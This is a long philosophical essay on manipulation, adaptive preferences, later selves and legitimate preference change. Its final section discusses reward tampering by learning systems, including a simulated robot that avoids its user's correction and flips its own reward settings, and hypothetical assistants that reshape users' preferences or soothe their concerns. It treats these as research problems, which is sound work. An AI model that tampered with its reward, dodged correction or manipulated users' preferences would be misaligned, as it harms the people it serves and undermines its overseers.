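Klenk thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to what manipulators intend and too little to what they fail to care about. On his view, people manipulate others when they choose a method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons to them. His examples include a politician who gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment, but only because these arguments win elections, and a school cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. Neither wants to mislead anyone,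 but each chooses a method because it works, and would presumably have chosen another if that had worked better.

The engagement algorithm fits this description closely. It scores a notification by how many people open it, regardless of whether it tells them anything relevant to that decision. If 15% had opened the message about the pianist, the algorithm would have kept it instead. Klenk's theory seems to imply that this would also be manipulation, even though the message contains a good reason to open the app. This is odd, but he can treat it like the politician's arguments, since users would have received a good reason only by luck. His definition also seems to cover people who choose a smart suit for an interview because of its effect. If so, manipulation must sometimes be a very minor fault.

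A more serious objection is that negligence requires someone who could have taken care, and an algorithm could not have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a way around this: the algorithm would be manipulative if its designers did not take enough care to keep it from treating users manipulatively.

This combination of Klenk's view with responsibility for designers seems the best answer. It requires somebody to have aimed at an effect on users, which rules out influences like hot afternoons, but it doesn't require anybody to have planned to mislead or upset them. It also extends easily to lasting preferences. A company that rewards its software for the hours Finley spends watching, and never checks whether Finley's new tastes respond to anything except repetition, is careless about how those tastes form. It is harder to say how much checking would be enough, since no company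 can review every message its software sends. A careful company might also accidentally change Finley's tastes as much as a careless one would, so even if nobody manipulated Finley, Finley might no longer be in charge of those tastes.

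## Preferences adapted to limited options

People can also stop wanting something when nobody has tried to influence them. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour and no longer wants them. In *Sour grapes*, Jon Elster (1982) calls preferences "adaptive" when people form them by adjusting what they want to what they can get. Elster uses them to argue against utilitarianism, the view that a society should choose whatever best satisfies its members' wants. A utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since the fox thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so only because he already believed he couldn't have them, so his lack of interest is a poor reason for keeping them from him.

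### Drives and plans

Suppose Daniel takes a job on a remote island where nobody plays jazz, and a year later he no longer misses it. Wanting things one can't have is unpleasant, and people sometimes stop wanting them without noticing, which Elster attributes to a drive to reduce frustration. If this happened to Daniel, he would find himself thinking that jazz was always overrated. Alternatively, he might realise why he was unhappy and deliberately take up fishing and folk songs. Elster calls this character planning and finds it in Stoic and Buddhist philosophy. Daniel would then be acting on a higher-order preference, because he wants to want what the island offers.

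The two processes often have different results. Drives usually make people value what they can't have less, while planners try to value what they can have more. A man in an imperfect marriage, for example, can dwell on the faults of the women who rejected him or on the good points of his wife. Drives also tend to overshoot, so that people want less than they could get. But Elster thinks that in general we can distinguish the two only by finding out how the preference arose, which the historical test also requires.

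Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never draws this distinction satisfactorily. Elster calls the drive a causal process, but deliberate planning has causes too. He says it works behind a person's back, but so does getting hungry, which hardly threatens autonomy. He also says that only planning involves higher-order preferences, but Marilyn Friedman describes a wife who wants to have only obedient desires, and so suppresses her reluctance to wash the dishes. Colburn adds that this higher-order preference may itself be a reaction to how few options an independent-minded woman has.

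Colburn himself proposes that sour grapes works only while the person is unaware of it. The fox could not go on thinking the grapes were sour if he knew he thought so only because he couldn't reach them. Daniel's plan to enjoy fishing, by contrast, doesn't depend on his being unaware of it. Colburn's proposal resembles the theory that manipulation is hidden influence, but it doesn't require anyone to hide the influence.

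### Whether the preference would survive more options

Elster also offers a test that doesn't require looking into anyone's past. If someone wants to do something, is free to do it, and knows she is also free not to do it, the lack of an alternative cannot be what makes her want it. He adds that people who want many things they can't have probably don't generally adapt their wants to their options. If Daniel loves the island's folk songs but still complains about the lack of jazz, we have more reason to trust his love of folk songs.

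A second test compares how a person ranks the same things before and after their options change. Elster allows a preference to fade into indifference, or indifference to sharpen into a preference, but he treats a complete reversal as a sign that the person is not autonomous. A fox who gives up on grapes has no reason to start preferring strawberries to raspberries if he used to prefer raspberries. Elster's more serious example is a man who ends up in a concentration camp. His rankings are:

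- as a free man: civilian ≻ prisoner ≻ guard
- in the camp, where he can be only a prisoner or a guard: guard ≻ civilian ≻ prisoner

He used to rank being a guard below being a free civilian or a prisoner, and now he ranks it above being a free civilian. If he had only become indifferent between being a civilian and being a prisoner, and still ranked both above being a guard, Elster would have credited him with truly Stoic self-mastery.

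Elster's test of freedom to do otherwise is less reliable for preferences that took a lifetime to form. A woman who grew up where girls could not go to school may have no wish to study when a college opens nearby in her forties. She knows she is free to enrol, so by Elster's test the lack of an alternative does not explain her preference, though forty years without one probably explain much of it. Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, considers Elster's account rather narrow because it covers only people who once wanted what they could not have. A preference that disappears as soon as better options become available probably depended on their absence, but one that persists may also have formed because of it.

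Learning can also be mistaken for adaptation. A farm labourer who moves to the city and comes to prefer it may have discovered what city life is like, or may just have got used to it. Elster suggests checking whether the preference changes if the labourer moves back, since one based on learning would usually last and an adapted one would reverse. He admits that this test is imperfect, because some addictions are irreversible too.

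### Contented people in bad conditions

In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, the economist Amartya Sen (1987) explains that people with little hope of change may take pleasure in small mercies and want only what seems feasible, which protects them from disappointment. Their deprivation then barely shows in measures of welfare based on happiness or satisfied desire. They may even come to accept an unequal order as legitimate and so help to maintain it. Observers had reported that a typical rural Indian woman, if asked about her own welfare, would either not understand the question or answer by describing her family's welfare.

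Population figures show how badly off many of these women were. There were about 106 women for every 100 men in Europe and North America at the time, but only 97 in less developed countries as a whole. Sen calculated that India would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio had matched the African average. He linked such gaps to unequal care, and surveys of satisfaction cannot include women who have died of neglect.

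Nussbaum met severely malnourished women in a desert area outside Mahabubnagar, in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Their village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme to raise their awareness, they had apparently felt no anger about this, and they did not think of themselves as malnourished or their surroundings as unhealthy. Afterwards they pressed the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor, kept flies off their food, and washed more often. They answered "We are cleaner now", almost in chorus, when Nussbaum asked about the biggest change in their lives.

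The programme also made them much more discontented, so a measure based on satisfied wants might count it as a harm. Elster describes the same problem with the Industrial Revolution, supposing that it made people materially better off but raised their aspirations even faster. The invented numbers below show total satisfaction in each society, judged by the wants people had before the change and by those they had after it.

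| | Pre-industrial society | Industrial society |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by the old wants | 10 | 8 |
| Judged by the new wants | 4 | 7 |

A utilitarian who considers only how people rank the two societies can't recommend either, because the people in each prefer their own. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction must recommend the pre-industrial society, where people with the old wants score 10, over the industrial one, where people with the new wants score only 7. Elster finds this unacceptable. If satisfaction always mattered more than autonomy, he says, we could solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers. He concedes that some of the frustration might come from unrealistic expectations rather than higher aspirations, and that the two are hard to separate.

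One way to try to avoid the problem is to correct people's preferences with facts. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed counting only the desires that survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly reflects on the available information without any appeal to values. One of his examples is a wealthy man who grew up fatherless in the Depression and still wears second-hand clothes and eats stale bread. Nussbaum replies that nobody can call the man's desire for money exaggerated without some view of how much money it is reasonable to want. Facts about hygiene may have done much to change preferences in the village. Facts would have changed less for Jayamma, another woman Nussbaum interviewed. The brick kiln where Jayamma worked paid women less than men for heavier work. She already knew this, and saw no point in getting upset about something that would not change.

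Nussbaum therefore starts from a list of central capabilities, things that everyone should be able to do or be, whether or not they choose to. Critics call it brainwashing when feminists challenge women's existing preferences in this way. Nussbaum replies, in part, that the village women are happy with the improvements and would not go back. That isn't enough on its own, since the brainwashed Beth wouldn't go back to her old values either. A better reply is that the women could find out for themselves what clean water and fewer flies did for them, so their new preferences responded to the actual effects of the changes.

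### Whether an adapted preference is the person's own

Sen and Nussbaum could be right that satisfied wants are a poor measure of welfare even if the people who have them are fully autonomous. Feminist philosophers disagree about Elster's further claim that adaptive preferences are not autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and willingly moves to another city for his career. She rarely forms interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She has no mixed feelings about this, so she passes Frankfurt's test.

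Historical tests have trouble with similar cases. Paul Benson describes a successful and popular eighteen-year-old student who feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look", and who spends a lot of time and money on her appearance. Benson thinks the norms behind this concern are so deeply ingrained in her that she would not have resisted acquiring it even if she had paid attention to how it developed, so she passes Christman's test.

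Substantive theories of autonomy deal with such cases by building values into the idea of autonomy itself. On strong versions, some preferences, such as a preference for subservience, can never be autonomous. Natalie Stoljar has argued that a woman is not autonomous when false norms of femininity motivate her. One difficulty is that people may knowingly choose lives of obedience, as nuns do. Stoljar points out in her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that if such people cannot count as autonomous, the word applies only to ways of life that a particular outlook approves of.

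Weaker versions allow people to want anything, but require them to have certain attitudes towards themselves. Benson argues, as do Catriona Mackenzie and Stoljar, that people need self-respect and trust in their own judgment to form a point of view that is their own. They call autonomy relational, partly because other people can damage these attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that experiences and psychological conditions that involve nobody else can damage them too. Requiring these attitudes explains what may be wrong in Hill's example better than banning subservience does, because a wife who has considered her own wishes and puts her husband's first is different from one who has never thought that her wishes count. But the requirement should not be too demanding, since someone with a low opinion of herself may still know that she wants to leave her job.

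### Bargains and paternalism

Serene Khader objects that many apparently adaptive preferences are reasonable bargains under unjust conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Uma Narayan's description of a community of Sufi Pirzadi women in India who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. The women acknowledge that this limits their education and movement and makes them dependent on men, but they also value the modesty it expresses and the standing it gives them above other Muslim women. They have not persuaded themselves that the education they miss is worthless, as the fox in the fable persuaded himself that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour.

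The same may be true of Vasanti, another woman Nussbaum interviewed, who stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but part of what women have to put up with, especially before her husband's vasectomy, when she still hoped for children. She eventually left, and now helps other women report abuse to the police. If she had adapted as the fox did, she would have decided that the beatings were not so bad. She seems to have wanted safety all along, though Nussbaum adds that she did not know at the time that the law or her rights protected her. A bargain can therefore be reasonable given what someone knows, even if she is wrong about her options.

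Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, also worries about defining autonomy to require good social conditions. People usually appeal to autonomy to stop others from interfering with them for their own good. If oppression by itself makes someone non-autonomous, the most oppressed people have the least protection against such interference. On that definition, an aid worker would have to respect a rich man's decision to smoke but could override a Pirzadi woman's decision to veil.

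Defenders of relational theories can reply that people who lack autonomy need help becoming autonomous, which need not involve overriding anyone. Diana Meyers, for example, praises education programmes on female genital cutting that invite women to explore their own feelings and to imagine the lives of women who share their religion but not their culture. The reply is fair in principle, but an official who has decided that a woman's refusal isn't really her own will find that refusal easy to ignore.

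Khader instead judges these preferences by their effect on a person's flourishing. Her 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* focuses on preferences that conflict with basic flourishing, that people formed in conditions bad for it, and that they would probably give up in better ones. She thinks outsiders should still consult the people who have them. On this approach, Daniel's loss of interest in jazz on the island is harmless if he has friends and enough to eat, while the village women's acceptance of dirty water was harmful. Someone still has to define flourishing, as Nussbaum does with her list. But Khader seems right that a preference can be bad for someone and still be her own, which leaves room to say that Hill's wife has lost something that the Pirzadi women may have kept.

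### Controlling the options

A preference can therefore be defective even if nobody has tampered with it. The fox doesn't direct the change in what he wants and can't stop it, so the change does poorly by Ammann's criterion for legitimacy. Noticing that the grapes were out of reach was enough to change what the fox wanted, whereas Elsa changed because the contaminated water altered her brain.

This also affects how we should judge people who control what others can have. The political theorist Steven Lukes suggested that the supreme exercise of power is getting people to have the desires you want them to have. Elster accepts that rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, but he thinks this contentment usually arises because it eases the subjects' own frustration. Following the historian Paul Veyne, he adds that rulers can produce such contentment only if they don't deliberately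 try to.

That last claim seems too strong, because a ruler who controls the options may only need to wait for people's preferences to adapt. The man who got a student's university course cancelled at first changed only her situation. Five years later, she may say that university was never really for her, and no longer want the place or hold a grievance against him. If he was counting on this, he changed what she wanted by using her own drive to reduce frustration. If he cancelled the course only to save money, he did not manipulate her, but he still helped to shape her preferences.

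Every shopkeeper and town council controls some of other people's options, and most of them do nothing wrong. Such control matters more when it covers more of a person's life and when the person can't look elsewhere. A village shop that stocks no jazz records has little power over anyone's taste, while a husband who decides what his wife may spend, where she may go and whom she may see has a great deal of power over hers. In either case, whoever restricts the options can't fairly cite the resulting contentment as evidence that the restriction was harmless.

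The same applies to the assistant that fills Daniel's evenings with nothing but jazz. His satisfaction is weak evidence that he would choose this, since he doesn't know what he is missing. Stronger evidence would be that he still chose jazz when the assistant regularly let other invitations through. But exposure to alternatives should have a limit. Elster warns that people raised in the countryside every second year would choose better between country and city, but would have less character.

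## Which self should judge the change: the earlier, the later or the one changing

Giving a person more options can show what they prefer now, but it doesn't settle whether their present or earlier preference should count when the two differ. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Derek Parfit (1973) imagines a nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he asks her to promise never to agree, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

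Years later the husband's ideals have faded, and he asks his wife to revoke the document. Parfit supposes that nobody has drugged or deceived him and that nothing else clouds his judgment. Most people believe that someone who receives a promise can always waive it if he is of sound mind. A smoker who begs for the cigarettes he asked a friend to withhold is an easy exception, because addiction clouds his judgment. If the wife still thinks she is bound, she must believe that her husband is in some sense not the man she made the promise to.

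Parfit thinks there is such a sense. On what he calls the Complex View, a person's survival consists in bodily and psychological continuity, including links of memory, intention and character, which vary in strength. He compares this to the survival of a nation. Once we know how far the Norman Conquest disrupted England's people and political system, there is no further fact about whether the same nation survived. When the links within a person's life weaken, it may be more accurate to speak of an earlier and a later self. Parfit claims that this makes the wife's view more plausible, but not that it proves her right.

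But if she is right that the older man is a different person, the young man has a stronger claim to her loyalty and a weaker claim to the land, because the estates would belong to his later self and he would be giving away another person's property. Parfit notes that if someone makes a promise on behalf of all his later selves, one can plausibly reply that he can bind only his present self. If the two men are the same person, the older one can release her from her promise. Either way, it is hard to see how the earlier self could have final authority over a change this deep.

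### Agreeing in advance

Advance decisions about medical care raise the same problem. A person may write instructions for her treatment, then develop dementia and want something different once the law no longer considers her competent to change them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Transformative Experience* observes that if she has changed deeply enough, holding her to the old instructions is like holding her to someone else's preferences.

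Prior consent can also be uninformed. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you could not have learned without it and also changes your core preferences. She imagines a one-time chance to become a vampire, which all your friends and relatives have already taken and say is the best thing ever. Her main real example is becoming a parent.

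Several philosophers think Paul exaggerates our ignorance. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Others argue that such knowledge isn't always necessary, because it is rational to look into a mystery box if everyone who does so has a good experience, even one they can't describe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul replies that people who rely on such evidence aren't choosing on the basis of what the experience will be like for them, and that an authentic choice requires them to value it for themselves. She suggests that they could choose in order to discover who they will become. That seems a poor reason for having a child, and it doesn't help someone choose between two options that would both transform them.

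The mystery box is a good reply to Paul as long as looking inside doesn't change people's standards. If looking inside made everyone love boxes, their reviews would be equally good. The vampires' reports are less useful because becoming a vampire may have changed what they count as a good life.

Prior consent still matters. A woman who decides to have a child, knowing that parenthood will change her in ways she can't foresee, has taken that risk herself, and nobody has used her for their own purposes. Her consent is good evidence about how the change began. It is much weaker evidence that she will be better off, and it cannot show that she should later be bound by what she agreed to.

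### Being glad afterwards

The later self at least knows what the new life is like. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein gave this self a large role when they defended nudges, which steer people towards a choice while leaving them free to make another. They said nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Their standard example of a nudge is a retirement plan that enrols employees unless they opt out.

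Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, acknowledge that this standard respects people's own judgment, but they find it indeterminate for transformative choices, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. They suggest that facts about welfare might break the tie, though there are serious doubts about whether the goods in two such different lives can be compared. Without a way to break the tie, whoever does the nudging can pick either outcome and meet the standard, and the standard can't rule out any influence that reliably makes people approve of it.

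Sometimes we can check whether a person's approval depends on how the options were presented. Collins, in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes an exchange about Thomas, who will be happy with his decision about an operation whichever way his doctor nudges him. Sunstein treats this as a real preference that the nudge produced. His critic replies that the doctor has only directed Thomas's attention to the benefits, so he approves while he is thinking in those terms. If so, another doctor could describe the drawbacks and see whether Thomas still approves. This check would work less well on Elsa, whom the cult taught to love jazz, because she may hear every criticism of the cult and still be glad she joined.

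Even without a manipulator, expecting to be glad of a choice is a bad reason to make it. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. She knows that if she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait, but she should obviously wait anyway. One fault in reasoning "I'll be glad I did it" is that it ignores what she wants when she chooses.

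Pettigrew illustrates a second fault with two menus. On the first, a diner takes a pill that makes him love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and he gets the sorbet. On the second, a different pill makes him hate both desserts, the ice cream slightly less than the sorbet, and he gets the ice cream.

| | Value of sorbet to him after the pill | Value of ice cream to him after the pill | What he gets |
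|---|---|---|---|
| First menu | 8 | 10 | Sorbet, worth 8 |
| Second menu | −9 | −8 | Ice cream, worth −8 |

The first menu is clearly better, even though only the second leaves him glad that he didn't get the other dessert. Being glad means that, given his new tastes, he prefers what he got to the alternative, and he can prefer it while having a miserable time.

We could instead compare how much he enjoys each dessert, 8 against −8. That works for desserts, but as a general rule it would justify giving people any pill that made them adore whatever they were going to get anyway. The assistant that soothed away Alice's worries about her health did much the same.

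### Weighing one self against another

Pettigrew's own solution gives every self a say. He treats a person as a corporate body whose members are that person's past, present and future selves, with the present self as chief executive. Each self values the outcome of an option to some degree, and the chief executive should choose the option with the highest weighted average. When the outcomes are certain, the value of option *a* is

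V(a) = α₁U₁(a) + α₂U₂(a) + … + αₙUₙ(a),

where U₁(a) is how much the first self values what happens if the person chooses *a*, α₁ is the weight that self receives, and the weights add up to 1. When the outcomes are uncertain, the person also averages over their probabilities, using only the present self's beliefs.

He applies this to Fernando, a modern counterpart of Parfit's Russian. Fernando's pension scheme offers to give 10% of his pension to effective charities once he retires, and he can't reverse the decision. Fernando likes the idea now, but he expects that in retirement he will want his children to have the money. With invented valuations, the result depends on the weights.

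| | Opt in | Opt out |
|---|---|---|
| Value to Fernando now | 10 | 4 |
| Value to Fernando in retirement | 2 | 9 |
| Average with half the weight on each self | 6 | 6.5 |
| Average with 70% of the weight on the present self | 7.6 | 5.5 |

Pettigrew thinks Fernando should opt in, because a self deserves more weight the more closely it is connected to the one choosing. He discusses three kinds of connection: shared memories and beliefs, shared values, and sacrifices one self made that benefit the other. The third kind gives past selves a claim. Blandine spent her youth practising music instead of seeing her friends, and studied hard so that she could support herself as a musician. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and decided to become a physicist. Her university place depends on that studying, so Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give some weight to what her earlier selves were working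 for. But the philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange to decide anything on the basis of what one wanted ten years ago.

Making a self's weight depend on shared values also gives some protection against extreme future selves. Suppose the retired Fernando would value opting out at 90 instead of 9. With fixed weights, his wishes would outweigh everything else. On Pettigrew's view, such a self is further from the present Fernando's values and so receives less weight. A manipulator therefore couldn't justify the change simply by making the victim's new preference very intense.

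Pettigrew finds almost no rational rules for setting the weights, and the few constraints he accepts seem to him more moral than rational. He mostly offers considerations that a person might reflect on. This is reasonable in a theory meant to help people with their own decisions, but it makes the theory less useful for judging a change that has already happened. The young Russian and the landowner would each give the other little weight because they share so few values, and both would be applying the method correctly.

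According to the encyclopedia, Paul thinks it is wrong to treat one's future selves like other people, and she doubts that we can compare how strongly different selves value things. Preference manipulation raises a further difficulty, because the formula doesn't account for how a self came by its values. If a cult and a year of careful thought changed a person equally, the formula could give the two resulting selves equal weight. Pettigrew says that his list of connections is probably incomplete, so he could add the origin of a self's values to it, but he would then need a separate account of which origins are acceptable.

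Pettigrew's verdicts on two of his own examples depend on whether the person's values have really changed. Bill, a lifelong atheist, is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks Bill's values haven't changed and that he is only tempted to act against them, so Bill should not call one. Brenda, also an atheist, stands before Michelangelo's *Pietà* day after day on a trip to the Vatican and finds God. On the way home she is fatally injured in a car accident and calls for a priest. Pettigrew finds this permissible because her values have really changed. He may be right about both, but terror can change people's values as well as distract people from them. Brenda's conversion is easier to respect partly because it happened over several days when nothing was frightening her.

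### Working towards a value

Parfit and Pettigrew mostly consider a self before the change and a self after it. Agnes Callard (2016), in *Proleptic Reasons*, focuses more on the person who is changing. Someone who sets out to appreciate classical music can't yet see its full value, so she can't be acting on a music lover's reasons. Callard says the learner acts on a proleptic reason, a provisional reason for pursuing a value that she knows she doesn't yet grasp properly.

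Callard told the interviewer Richard Marshall that such a reason has one part that appeals to what the person already cares about and another that points to what she hopes to care about. A student in a music class, for example, cares about getting a good grade, but she is embarrassed by this and wants to become someone who listens for the music's sake. Callard calls this process aspiration. An ambitious person, by contrast, already understands the value of what she is after, as someone who wants to make a million dollars may. An aspirant is trying to acquire a desire, which Callard thinks is more like learning than deciding.

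The idea of aspiration helps with Paul's problem. Thomason explains in a review of Callard's 2018 book *Aspiration* that a person can act rationally on a conception of the good that she knows to be slightly wrong. People who decide to have a child have often spent years imagining it and watching other parents, so the decision is one moment in a longer process. Daniel is an aspirant too, since each week of listening gave him a better idea of what he had been missing in jazz.

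A less sympathetic review, *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, argues that Callard's aspirants have no desire for their pursuits, only intellectual respect for them. The objection has some force against the music student, who seems to study music because it is good for her rather than because she enjoys it. Many people come to love music because they enjoy some of it at once and want more. But an account of aspiration could allow for early pleasure, as long as the person also understands that there is more to find.

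It is harder to distinguish aspiration from indoctrination. Callard says that aspirants take classes, imitate mentors, resist temptations to give up, and sometimes pretend even to themselves that they enjoy the work. A recruit to a cult may do all of this, hoping to acquire a wisdom that she can't yet understand. Callard's answer is that people can't aspire to bad values, because aspiration is a way of learning and nobody can learn what isn't so. But to apply this, we must know whether the cult's values are bad, which the recruit is in no position to judge. It also doesn't help when the value is harmless, such as a love of jazz. Someone halfway through a change would find it more useful to know whether she could still leave.

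### Being able to stop

Nora Ammann's criterion for legitimate change focuses on the self that is changing, because it depends on how far the person directs the process and can slow, halt or redirect it. Elsa may have gone to her first cult meetings freely, but the cult's methods then exploited her psychology and weakened her ability to change course. Finley could always close the app, though compulsive watching may have made this harder.

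Ammann presents her criterion as a starting point and says she would like to test it on parenting and education. Small children don't choose the values their parents teach them and have little power to resist, so a strict reading would make nearly all upbringing illegitimate. A looser reading would consider how much control the child has later. Parents who teach a child to read, argue and look after herself give her the means to reject whatever else they taught her.

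Some choices are hard to postpone that long. Doctors prefer to give deaf children cochlear implants before age three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the choice affects how the child will perceive the world and whether she grows up in a deaf or a hearing community, each of which offers goods the other lacks. The child can't direct the process, and waiting until she can may close off one of these lives. Ammann's criterion gives the parents little guidance, because neither option leaves the child free to change course.

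Therapy is easier to judge, at least when the patient has sought it. A depressed woman who has stopped caring about her friends might take a drug that restores her interest in them. The drug alters her preferences chemically, as the cult's drugs altered Elsa's, but she asked for it, can report what it is doing to her, and can stop taking it. If she is too ill to decide and others treat her against her will, she has no control over the change as it happens. Many people would still accept the treatment if it restored her ability to run her own life. As with children, it seems right to count the control that a change creates as well as the control the person has during it. A cult may also claim to set people free, so the best evidence that they have gained control is whether they can later reject those who changed them, as a recovered patient does when she dismisses her psychiatrist.

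A reader of Ammann's essay objected that some changes might be acceptable even though nobody could interrupt them, if the person wants them now and would still want them after learning and thinking much more. The reader compared such a change to crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping halfway is dangerous. Ammann saw the appeal of the example, but she doubted that there is a single answer to what a better-informed version of a person would want, or that anyone could find it out in practice. She accepted that her criterion will sometimes rule out good changes, but thought that abandoning it would risk much worse changes.

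Her caution is well placed when one party wants to change another, since anyone can claim to know what a person would want on reflection. But it is too strict for people's own decisions. Parents can't stop being parents when they notice their priorities shifting, yet few of them have undergone an illegitimate change. A better standard would count a person as directing the process if she knowingly begins it, even if she gives up the power to halt it. For such cases, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit sensibly advised making big decisions gradual and revocable where possible, for example by living together before marrying.

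### Preferences about how preferences change

Another approach is to ask people which kinds of influence they accept. Franklin and colleagues distinguish meta-preferences, which are about what one's preferences are or should become, from preference-change preferences, which are about how they form. Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, values seriousness above everything but would like to value it a little less. He feels sure he will if he spends more time with his friend Gail, who he thinks strikes the right balance. His wish to value seriousness less is a meta-preference. If he is happy to pick up frivolity from Gail but would refuse a pill with the same effect, he also has a preference-change preference.

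Meta-preferences shouldn't automatically override ordinary preferences. Pettigrew denies that they have a veto, and Franklin and colleagues similarly say that a weak meta-preference should not override a strong ordinary preference. Giang's mild wish to be more frivolous wouldn't justify pulling him away from a book he loves.

Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible preference change and from manipulation, but don't define the boundaries exactly. Their examples suggest that learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are permissible, while subliminal influence and induced addiction are not. They also question the common defence that nudges influence only behaviour. People often come to like what they are used to doing, so someone who agrees to have her behaviour steered may find that her preferences change too.

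Their proposal would let people set different limits. One person might welcome an app that makes her keener on exercise, while another might accept facts about exercise but no daily reminders. The problem is that they move from the preferences people have to the preferences people have good reason to have. They conclude that people have strong reason to prefer influences that are not manipulative, are meant to serve their best interests and support their goals. Someone who doesn't mind manipulation would then be making a mistake, and we would need an independent account of manipulation to say so. Many people also have no settled view about how their tastes should form, and Finley probably never thought about it before the clips started.

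An influence can also change the preferences by which people judge influences, as when Elsa comes to approve of the cult's methods. Franklin and colleagues don't say what should happen then. We could appeal to a higher preference about how those preferences should change, but the cult may have changed that too. Like Frankfurt's series of desires about desires, this series of higher preferences has no natural end.

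Judging the change by the views a person held before the influence began gives the right answer about Elsa, but not about everyone. Suppose a woman's strict sect taught her that no outsider's book should change her mind. At university she reads one out of curiosity, then many more, and comes to think that people should let books change their minds. By her original standard, this change was illegitimate. Relying on that standard would give the sect a permanent veto over changes to her views, much like the one the young Russian wanted over his later self.

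A more promising rule is to give no weight to approval that the influence itself produced. The student's new respect for books came from reading them, and Daniel's view that his weeks of listening were well spent came from the listening, so neither can serve as evidence. The influence may still have been acceptable, but we must look for evidence that it didn't create. Daniel wanted to like jazz before he started. The student had no such wish, but she chose each book, could have stopped after any of them, and was free to read the sect's replies. Elsa's approval of the cult has no comparable support, because the drugs and psychological pressure that produced it also made it harder for her to leave.

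## How a learning system comes to be rewarded for changing preferences

A system trained on people's ratings receives the full reward for their approval even when its own influence produced that approval, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever raised the score.

### Tampering with a score

Everitt and Hutter break the process that produces a system's reward into parts. Sensors or other sources supply information about the world, and a reward function, usually a computer program, turns it into a number. Good reward functions are hard to write by hand, so developers often train them on human feedback. A system can raise its reward by interfering with the information, the reward function or the feedback.

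A system can change its reward function. Some versions of the game Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through certain sequences of moves, and a capable enough system could use this to set its own score. In a 1954 experiment, rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed the button that stimulated it until they forgot to eat and sleep. A system can also falsify the function's inputs. For example, an imaginary self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to have arrived, and stops driving. Everitt and Hutter count feedback tampering, which means interfering with the feedback that trains the reward function, as a form of tampering with the function.

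They illustrate it with a simulated robot that pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds. At each step the score is

R = d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area),

where d and r are settings of +1 or −1. By mistake, d starts at −1 and r at +1. Walking past the user corrects both settings, but the robot can also step on two tiles that flip them. Say that one diamond and two rocks are within reach. If the robot accepts the correction, it can score at most 1 per step. If it avoids the user, it can score 2 by delivering the rocks, and if it also flips d, it can score 3 by delivering everything. The best strategy for an ordinary reinforcement learner is to set both to +1 and collect the lot.

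A person can be involved at any of these points. Everitt and Hutter mention computer scientist Stuart Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms get more likes by influencing users' emotions. If he is right, and the algorithms' task is to serve useful content, existing systems already tamper with their reward. Alice's assistant, which soothed away her worries about health, is harder to classify. If her ratings train a reward function, the soothing is feedback tampering, but if her satisfaction is itself the score, she takes the place of the reward function, and soothing her is more like rewriting the program. If the assistant had told her that her fried chicken was steamed, it would have falsified the inputs, because it would have misled her about the meal without changing her standards.

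But a person, unlike a circuit, has a claim not to be altered. When a robot flips its own settings, the harm is that the designers get rocks, and an engineer can flip the settings back. Alice would have a complaint about what the assistant did to her even if it performed its task perfectly, and nobody may simply change her preferences back.

The definition of tampering also depends on the designers' intent, since tampering means breaking the conditions under which they expect the reward function to match the one they had in mind. If a snack company intends its software to make people crave snacks, software that does so has completed its task without tampering. Everitt and Hutter also assume, for simplicity, a single intended task that stays fixed. A robot that shields a correct reward function from change protects its task, but an assistant that kept Alice's tastes fixed for life would harm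 her.

### A model in which the person changes

In 2024 Carroll and colleagues proposed a model without a fixed reward function. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of reinforcement learning, in which a system moves through a series of situations by choosing actions and collects a reward at each step. They then allowed the person's evaluations to change, partly in response to what the system does. The model has these parts:

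- sₜ is the situation outside the person at step t.
- θₜ is the person's cognitive state at step t, which includes anything that affects how they evaluate what happens.
- aₜ is the action that the system takes at step t.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is the probability that this action leads to a particular next situation and next cognitive state.
- R(θ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to that step.
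- π is the system's policy, its rule for choosing actions.
- H is the horizon, the number of steps that count. They run from t = 0 to t = H − 1.

The score doesn't have to use the θ a person has at that moment. For example, Bob can say today how he would want the system to treat him if he became a conspiracy theorist.

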